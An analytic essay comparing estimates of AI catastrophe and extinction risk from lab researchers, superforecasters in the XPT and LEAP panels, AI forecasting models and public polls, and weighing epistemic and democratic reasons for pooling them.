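The best-known estimates from specialists come from individual statements rather than surveys. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and gave his figure of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

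Most of the people whose posts appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gave no number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probabilities for "literal extinction". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Most of the higher figures in that week's coverage were older. Axios put Hubinger's estimate next to Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% and Amodei's 2025 remark that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

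An average of these numbers isn't a reliable measure of the labs' view, because nobody drew up a list of researchers and asked them all, so nobody knows how many stayed silent or why. A researcher who thought the risk was one in a thousand had little reason to reply to a colleague's dramatic resignation, and would not fit in an article about experts who warn that AI could kill everyone. The average is probably too high, though Coxon claimed that senior people express more fear in private than in the press. If so, some high estimates are missing too.

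The figures aren't directly comparable. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower limit, so it could mean 11% or 60%. It refers to everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei's 25% has no deadline and no clear definition of what would count as going badly. The people posting were also answering one another in public, so their replies aren't independent.

If Marks's remark about seniority were true across the industry, it would matter a great deal for weighting by expertise. It could mean that people become more worried as they learn more, that the most worried people stay longest, or that the companies promote those who share their founders' views. An anonymous survey of all staff could at least establish whether the pattern exists.

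Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when the public hears "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job title, they assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. This is partly right. Hubinger is an expert on the state of alignment research, and his statement that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) deserves a lot of weight. But a probability of extinction also depends on whether anyone will build such a system within ten years and what it would do, and his job gives him less of an advantage in judging those questions.

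Specialists can also consider the same dangers and reach the opposite conclusion. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who regards cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks, said that week that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Whether Marcus counts as someone who studies AI risk depends on the organiser's test.

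### A group defined partly by its concern

Few people choose to study a danger they consider imaginary. If people enter the field because they already worry about AI, a high median estimate among them may reflect who joined as much as what they learned there.

Defenders of the specialists reply that this is true of every subject. Cardiologists think heart disease matters, and nobody ignores their estimates of how common it is. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that caring about a subject disqualifies a person from judging it. But cardiologists can check their estimates against hospital records, and one who finds that a condition is rarer than expected will still have plenty of patients. Someone who studies AI catastrophe and decides that the chance is one in a million has lost most of their reason to stay in the field, so the next survey of specialists will probably not include them.

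This kind of filter can only partly explain the high estimates. Even a 1% chance of human extinction would be reason enough for many people to devote a career to preventing it, so the filter should remove people who say one in a million and keep those who say 2%. Yet nobody in the published summit data answered below 5%. Either the invitations and a shared outlook narrowed the group further, or people who study the arguments closely tend to find them convincing. These explanations have opposite implications for how much weight the 25% deserves, and we can't tell from the survey which is right.

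On average, though, the summit attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, and only 15% chose technical safety research as one of the areas that most needed significantly more resources, so they weren't simply promoting their own specialism.

An organiser could reduce the problem by basing expertise on the work a person has done, whatever they concluded from it. Field and colleagues did something like this for their interviews. They searched for authors who had criticised or defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, and asked interviewees to recommend people who might disagree with them. A pool recruited this way could include both Hubinger and Marcus. It would probably still have too few sceptics, because people who think a danger is imaginary rarely write papers about it.

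## The case for asking people with a forecasting record

An organiser who worries that specialists entered their field because they already feared AI can look for people whose credentials are unrelated to AI. Some people are measurably better than others at estimating the probability of future events, and many who study forecasting would give these forecasters' estimates the most weight.

The argument starts from the claim that judging probabilities is a separate skill, which anyone can measure by comparing forecasts with what happens. The skill also seems to carry over partly between subjects, because much of it consists of general habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and adjusting an estimate gradually as news comes in. A good election forecaster should therefore be better than a beginner at forecasting epidemics, though perhaps with a smaller advantage than in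 forecasting elections.

Choosing people by their forecasting record is also hard to criticise as biased. People earn a record on questions about wars, elections and trade, regardless of their views on AI. An organiser who relies on it doesn't have to decide whether Hubinger or Marcus has the better arguments.

Knowing about AI may also matter less than it seems, because a catastrophe depends partly on whether governments would notice the danger in time, whether rival states would cooperate, and whether people could fight back. Geopolitical forecasters answer similar questions, and machine learning researchers have no special training in them. The usual reply is that geopolitical forecasters can draw on a long history, such as how often coups have succeeded, while there is no record of a species trying to control machines more intelligent than itself. These forecasters therefore have a good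 claim to be included if the main uncertainty is how people and governments would react, but their advantage is much smaller if it is what very capable AI systems would do.

### How people become superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to qualify. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament. The company that runs Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, added the others after they did very well on the site.

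One good year of forecasting could be luck, since twenty of a thousand people guessing at random would finish in the top 2%. Doing well repeatedly is better evidence of skill, and Murphy and colleagues cite research from 2015 which found that superforecasters did so over several years of geopolitical questions. Their advantage is also fairly large. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts had an error score of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters.

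Superforecasters were the top 2% of the people who volunteered to make forecasts in the tournament, and those volunteers may differ a lot from everyone else. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) describes superforecasters as people who outperform 98% of the population, which the tournament didn't measure.

The time span matters more for AI catastrophe. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within about two years, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

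### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before the XPT, nobody had looked at what superforecasters thought about human extinction, as the institute's research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, and others came from fields such as nuclear weapons and biology.

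Participants forecast answers to 59 questions in four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. In the final stage, participants could revise their forecasts further.

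Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked in time to pay bonuses in 2022, so for the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. The hope is that someone who understands a question well can also predict other careful people's answers. The organisers also offered prize money for persuasive written arguments, which gave participants a reason to share their best evidence.

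These were the medians for 2100. The experts in the first two rows are the AI experts, and those in the last two come from all the fields.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

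The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, so the superforecasters weren't dismissing every danger.

The superforecasters didn't dismiss AI either. Their 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction this century is about one in 260, and five times the chance they gave nuclear war. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave AI the largest share. A legislator who ignored AI because of their estimate would be drawing a conclusion that many of them didn't.

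The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. An argument about how AI systems behave can't explain why someone is also more worried about nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general, or from how they use small probabilities.

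### Why four months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters did not change each other's estimates much in four months of discussion. This is awkward for both groups. If the experts had strong evidence that the superforecasters lacked, the superforecasters, who are good at updating, should have moved towards them. At least some of the experts should likewise have lowered their estimates if the superforecasters had spotted a mistake in the experts' reasoning.

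Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when a question won't resolve for decades and they run little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. Those believers also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would predict.

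That fits their explanation, but also a simpler one. Someone can expect AI to develop at an ordinary pace until 2030 and still think it will be very dangerous by 2080, so only their long-range forecasts will look extreme. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants as a whole agreed more about AI in the near term than about its risks. The near-term questions will therefore do little to show which side was right.

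The institute's preferred evidence supports the lower estimates. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This result deserves only limited weight, because predicting forecasters' answers takes knowledge of forecasters, which a person can have while knowing little about AI.

The format may partly explain the lack of movement. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow written exchanges with a dozen or so mostly anonymous users. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback. By then, they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

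More time and a smaller group didn't settle the matter, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up lasted eight weeks and left the sceptics at 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, so haste doesn't explain the figure. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, but the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism, so 0.12% isn't what superforecasters in general believe.

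A bigger problem with the XPT figures is their age. Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the superforecasters' optimism about survival came from doubts that very capable AI would arrive at all. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, but it rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI, or AI with a similarly large effect, would exist by 2070. Anyone who now thinks such AI is likely by 2070 should probably use 1% rather than 0.38% as the superforecasters' view.

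### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched its LEAP panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Murphy and colleagues reported that November that the panel had 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. The organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult.

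The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, about three times as long as ESPAI respondents were told to expect. Superforecasters seem to have worked harder still, judging by the length of their written explanations. About 47% of their explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

In those first surveys, the two groups mostly agreed about the future of AI, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts' view. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters'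 average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some milestones. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. So doubt about powerful AI no longer explains well why superforecasters worry less. They may instead expect AI to turn out better. About 70% of them thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

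### Catastrophe and smaller harms in Wave 9

The institute asked about catastrophe in LEAP's Wave 9 survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It used the same threshold as the XPT and asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

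| AI catastrophe, median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also gave estimates without assuming either scenario, with medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2100 figure is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, despite almost four years of rapid progress in between. The most likely reason is that LEAP has different experts, so the lower figure shouldn't be read as a fixed group of experts changing its mind.

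The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives these catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether the gap between experts and superforecasters remains. The institute does report all three groups' answers about a much smaller event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The medians were 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

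Superforecasters were therefore the most pessimistic group on this question, though in the XPT they had been less worried about AI than the experts were. Both answers make sense if superforecasters rely on how often similar things have happened. Industrial accidents that kill 50 people are fairly common, and forecasters mostly expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. No machine has ever caused the deaths of a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters and AI risk specialists disagree about whether the absence of past cases should count for so much.

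Superforecasters don't generally give low numbers about AI, so an organiser can't correct for their caution by raising all their answers a little.

### The question about what the panel would say

LEAP's concern with accuracy led to a mistake in 2025. The institute wants questions it can score later, but people in 2030 may disagree about whether AI progress has been "rapid". It therefore asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described progress. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the first version of the report presented this share of panellists as a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

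The two aren't the same, as titotal, a pseudonymous forum writer, explained in a detailed post. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

so her answer to the survey question would be well above her credence in rapid progress. Some respondents may have given their own credence anyway. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread the question.

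The institute corrected the report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. Karger replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and that this question had no large effect on them. That seems fair for the report as a whole. But a reader would need the probability of rapid progress to combine the 2% and 10% in Wave 9 into one estimate, and the 23% doesn't measure it. The experts' direct answer of 5% is a better guide to that probability.

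Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the question, also argued that the "slow" scenario in Wave 9 already assumed considerable progress, including household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. If that's right, the 2% is an estimate for a world with that much progress, and the experts might have given a lower one for a world where AI stalled.

### AI systems with a forecasting record

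If forecasters are chosen for their record, some of the best qualified may now be AI models. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. In September the institute began publishing risk estimates from four leading models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their median probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, compared with 5% for the LEAP experts and 2.13% for the XPT superforecasters.

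This weakens the idea that a good record goes with a low p(doom), but it isn't strong evidence for the higher figure, because the models were presumably trained on much the same writing about AI risk, including published estimates by worried specialists. Their estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how much its performance drops on other kinds.

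### Short questions and a long one

The same doubt applies to human superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* objects that tournament questions are unusually clear-cut and don't represent messy real situations. Question writers choose events that will either have happened or not by a set date, and that usually have plenty of precedents. The XPT's participants made their forecasts for 2100 78 years ahead, about forty times as far as the longest questions on which the superforecasters had proved themselves.

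A record built mostly on elections and wars also shows little about whether someone can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk, the disagreement that matters here. An institute employee, commenting on the XPT in a personal capacity, expected question wording to sway superforecasters less than the public, but acknowledged that very little research has been done on forecasting low probabilities.

Superforecasters also haven't done especially well at forecasting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

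Supporters can answer that machine learning researchers and risk specialists have no comparable record even on short-term questions, and that some evidence of good judgement is better than none. This reply is reasonable if accuracy over two years is at least weakly related to accuracy over eighty. If the two are unrelated, a superforecaster is a careful generalist who has read about AI, and it's hard to see why that person's estimate should count for more than the estimate of someone who has studied AI for a decade.

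## The case for including the public

An AI catastrophe would kill people who are neither machine learning researchers nor tournament forecasters. There are two reasons to ask them about the risk as well. The epistemic reason is that a larger and more varied group may estimate the risk more accurately than a small group of similar people. The democratic reason is that people who face a danger should have a say in how their society judges it.

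An organiser who includes the public for accuracy should drop them if their answers make the estimate worse, but one who includes them for fairness may have to keep them anyway.

### Numbers and variety

The best-known argument for large groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a yes-or-no question with a right answer. Each voter has the same chance, p, of answering correctly, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anybody else's more likely. With an odd number of voters, n, the chance that the majority is right is

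Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 63% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is right about 0.1% of the time.

An organiser could turn credences into votes by asking people whether the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%. Nobody has measured whether ordinary people would do better or worse than a coin toss on this question. If they would do slightly better, and they answer independently, the majority in a national poll would almost certainly be right, but if they would do slightly worse, the majority would almost certainly be wrong, and polling more people would make that more certain.

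There is some reason to expect the worse case. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that this avoidance can carry over to averages. One cause is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the true risk were 0.1%, nobody could guess more than 0.1 percentage points too low, but a careless person could guess 50 points too high. Careless answers would therefore exaggerate a small risk and, for the same reason, understate a very large one.

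Independence is also implausible. Suppose 1,001 voters get their opinions from five newspapers with equal readerships, and each newspaper is independently right 55% of the time. The majority is then right about 59% of the time, as it would be with five independent voters. Similarly, if any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 1,001 people's answers removes about as much error as averaging the answers of five independent people.

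*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides an extreme example of a shared source. It reports a survey of people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the event, the 89 people who had answered both before and after gave a median probability of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development. They were presumably more interested in the subject than most people to begin with, and they had all just heard the same discussion, so counting their answers as 89 separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

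The general public shares sources too. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver brings up *Terminator*, a film about machines trying to wipe out humanity, and says that people relate to it. Millions of others have seen it. A reliable shared source can make people more accurate, but then a legislator could learn as much by reading the source as by polling its readers.

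People who know little about a subject often fall back on the same few ideas, so their errors don't cancel out as random ones would. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Only 24% mentioned AI, even though the researchers also counted "robots" and "computers." The other 76% may still have a view about AI, but many would probably have to invent a probability on the spot.

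Another argument for a broad group depends on variety. Let θ be the true value, pᵢ each person's answer and c the mean of all the answers. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (pᵢ − θ)² − average of (pᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the crowd's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the crowd's diversity. This follows from algebra and is true of any set of numbers. Since the variance can't be negative, the squared error of the mean can't be larger than the members' average squared error.

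Adding more varied people to a crowd can make it less accurate, although people sometimes take the identity to mean the opposite. Suppose three people answer 1%, 5% and 30%, and the right answer is 5%. Their mean is 12%, which is 7 points too high, and the identity gives 49 = 213.7 − 164.7. Now add a fourth person who says 64%. Diversity rises from 164.7 to 630.5, but the average individual error rises more, from 213.7 to 1,030.5. The mean is now 25%, which is 20 points too high. Both times, the crowd also did worse than its best member, who had the right answer. A newcomer improves the mean only by moving it closer to the right answer, and an organiser can't learn from the identity which newcomers will do that.

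The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a better case for variety in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that nobody knows in advance which perspectives a political problem will require, so the safest way to get the right ones is to include everybody, or a random sample. This argument has some force for AI catastrophe. An electrician who maintains a power grid may know how long a city could run after the grid's control systems failed, and a nurse may know what a hospital does when its computers go down, but few machine learning researchers know either.

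Landemore's argument relies heavily on people talking to one another before they decide. An electrician on a panel can explain how the grid works and change everyone's estimate. In a poll, the electrician gives one number among a thousand, and nobody hears the reasons for it. Her argument therefore supports including lay people in a discussion much more than it supports averaging in their probability estimates.

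There is good evidence that pooling can help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of XPT participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation. However, those participants were experts and superforecasters who had spent months on the questions, and members of the public were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress.

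### What pollsters ask

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times, but seldom for a probability. In mid-2025, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that 44% of respondents thought AI was generally a bad thing and 35% a good thing. These answers can't go into a pool of p(doom) estimates, because a person may call AI bad over job losses or fake videos without thinking it will kill everyone.

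Polls in autumn 2026 addressed the subject more directly. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

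Whether someone is "concerned" depends on both how likely they think something is and how bad it would be, so the answer isn't a probability. A 1% chance of human extinction is a good reason to be very concerned. Two people who both think the chance is 1% can also answer differently because one worries more in general. The 73% is therefore compatible with a median credence of 0.5% or 40%.

Words such as "moderate" and "somewhat likely" describe likelihood, but people interpret them differently. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research that found substantial mismatches between how expert panels and the public understand such terms. In the Politico poll, 63% of respondents chose "moderate" or stronger and 37% chose something stronger, so the median answer was "moderate". An organiser pooling this answer would have to decide whether "moderate" meant 2%, 10% or 30%, and would therefore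 set the public's median probability without the public's input.

Even the word "could" can be misread. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes the alarm that followed. The category indicates whether something can cause cancer, but many people thought it indicated how much cancer processed meat causes. Likewise, a respondent can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still doubt that it will.

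The response options also affect the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In a Pew survey with such an option, 37% took it, 52% were "more concerned than excited" about AI, and 9% were "more excited than concerned". All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so Americans' unease isn't just a product of the wording. But an organiser who wants to pool credences needs to know how large people think the risk is, which can't be inferred from their negative views.

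Public opinion also follows politics closely enough to cast doubt on whether people's errors are independent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AI had become far more capable since 2023, and people on both sides could see that. Perhaps liberals paid more attention to the evidence. But if people were taking their cue from politicians they trust, the thousands of answers in a poll mostly repeat a few party positions.

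### 5%, or 1 in 15 million

Surveys of the public have produced very different estimates. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its earlier survey of Americans, in which the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, the median for the same event was 2%.

The institute then tested how much the way it asked the question affected people's answers. It had recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies, and asked them for percentages. Their medians were close to those of the tournament's participants. For extinction from any cause, the public's median was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that he first wondered whether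 they had learned anything by asking the superforecasters and experts, when they could have asked random people on the internet.

The researchers later gave the same people a new version of the questions, which listed the odds of dying by lightning and nine other known probabilities, such as those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents answered by filling in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance".

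| Median for human extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000. The examples contained no new information about AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Format alone probably has some influence. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", so someone who wants to express slight worry might give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. But this seems unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000, and the examples probably account for most of it.

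A follow-up supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed the lowest-probability examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret their answers. He said these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only have meant that they considered the risk very low.

One explanation of the original 5% is that people use small percentages to mean "unlikely", without distinguishing between 5% and one in a million. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A podcast host asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist. When the host pressed her, she said maybe 15%, three times the median answer in ESPAI.

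On this explanation the first answers were far too high, but it doesn't follow that the second ones were right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If A stands for "my argument is sound" and X for the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of an argument that AI can't possibly kill everyone, and would put the risk at 1% if the argument were wrong. Their overall probability should then be 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the median of 1 in 30 million. A person would need an extraordinarily good argument to get as low as 1 in 30 million, and a list of rare events doesn't provide one.

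The most natural reading is that many respondents had no particular probability in mind, and that each version of the survey led them to produce a different one. This is a serious problem for the epistemic case. Suppose a pool gives equal weight to three XPT medians for extinction from AI: 3% for the AI experts, 0.38% for the superforecasters, and the public's median. If the public's median is 2%, the linear pool gives 1.8% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.3%. If it is 1 in 30 million, the linear pool falls to 1.1% and the geometric mean of odds to 0.016%, or about 1 in 6,300. An organiser who uses the geometric rule could therefore change the final estimate more than eighty-fold by choosing how to ask the public.

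The experiment also raises doubts about the other groups, since the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried it on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Commenters on the institute's announcement argued about this at length. One accepted that specialists would be less suggestible, but pointed out that with an effect of six orders of magnitude, they could be much less suggestible and still change their answers a thousandfold. So the public's instability isn't by itself a reason to trust everyone else.

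Better ways of asking may eventually make the public's estimates more accurate. Researchers can compare methods by testing them on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from wasp stings. Karger said early results from a few hundred people showed that some methods were more accurate than others, but warned that these results might not hold up. An organiser can't fix lay answers by scaling them all down, because the public's credences aren't always higher than the superforecasters'. On LEAP's question about a smaller AI disaster, they were half as high.

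### A say for those who face the risk

The democratic case is that a few companies and governments are making decisions that could kill everyone else, and the people at risk shouldn't have to accept somebody else's judgement of the danger. This argument doesn't depend on the public being good at estimating.

The philosopher David Estlund develops this idea in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know more than others about political questions, but denies that knowledge gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He also warns that a group chosen for its education may share biases that nobody has identified, and that these could do more harm than the education does good. This warning applies fairly directly here, because machine learning researchers earn their living from AI and many risk specialists earn theirs from studying its dangers.

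Estlund wants democratic procedures to be better than chance at finding good decisions as well as fair, since a coin toss is fair too. He regards Condorcet's theorem as irrelevant to showing that they are better than chance. His argument is about who may make binding decisions, but a pooled estimate binds nobody. A legislator who reads that the risk is 3% can ignore it. So it isn't obvious that leaving the public out of the pool takes away any authority they should have.

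If exposure to the risk gives people a claim to be in the pool, everyone alive has that claim, because extinction would affect them all. An American poll covers only about one person in 25, and even a carefully chosen American sample can't democratically represent the rest. Opinion elsewhere also looks different. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI.

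### How large a risk, and how much to accept

Many people would answer the democratic case by saying that experts or forecasters should estimate how large the risk is, and the public should decide how much risk to accept. Engineers, for example, estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but they have no special authority over whether the people living below it should accept that chance in return for cheap electricity.

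In a simple version, let p be the probability of catastrophe, L how bad the catastrophe would be, and B the benefit of going ahead. Someone who weighs expected costs against benefits goes ahead only if pL is less than B, or

p < B / L

The public's values belong on the right-hand side, in B and L. The credences belong on the left.

Polls suggest that people separate how risky they think AI is from what they want done about it. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. Only 37% thought the risk to humanity was "significant" or "almost certain", so at least 11% wanted a pause without rating the risk that highly. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump, 60% saw at least a moderate risk but only 44% supported a pause, so some saw a risk and didn't think it justified a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI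 acting on its own to harm people, yet want to slow its development rather than stop it.

Polls are much better used to ask people what they want than to ask for a p(doom). A person can know whether they want AI development to slow down without knowing how language models work. Fortune reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. A legislator can act on that result without converting it into a probability.

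Keeping estimates of risk separate from judgments about how much risk is acceptable also prevents double counting. Suppose a cautious citizen thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, considers that intolerable, and says 20% in a survey so that politicians will listen. If the legislature then sets a low limit on acceptable risk because the public is cautious, it counts the same caution twice. An adventurous citizen who understates the risk causes the opposite error.

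### Values inside the estimate

Value judgements also affect the estimate itself, which complicates an otherwise attractive division of labour. Philosophers of science have debated this since the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide how to act on them.

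A pooled estimate looks like what Jeffrey had in mind, but before anyone can report a probability, someone has to decide several things, including what counts as a catastrophe. That choice can change an estimate severalfold, as it did in the XPT, and skill in machine learning doesn't help anyone make it. Someone who cares most about humanity's long-term survival might choose extinction, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might choose a much lower threshold. If the public counts permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe, an estimate that leaves it out will be too low for their purposes.

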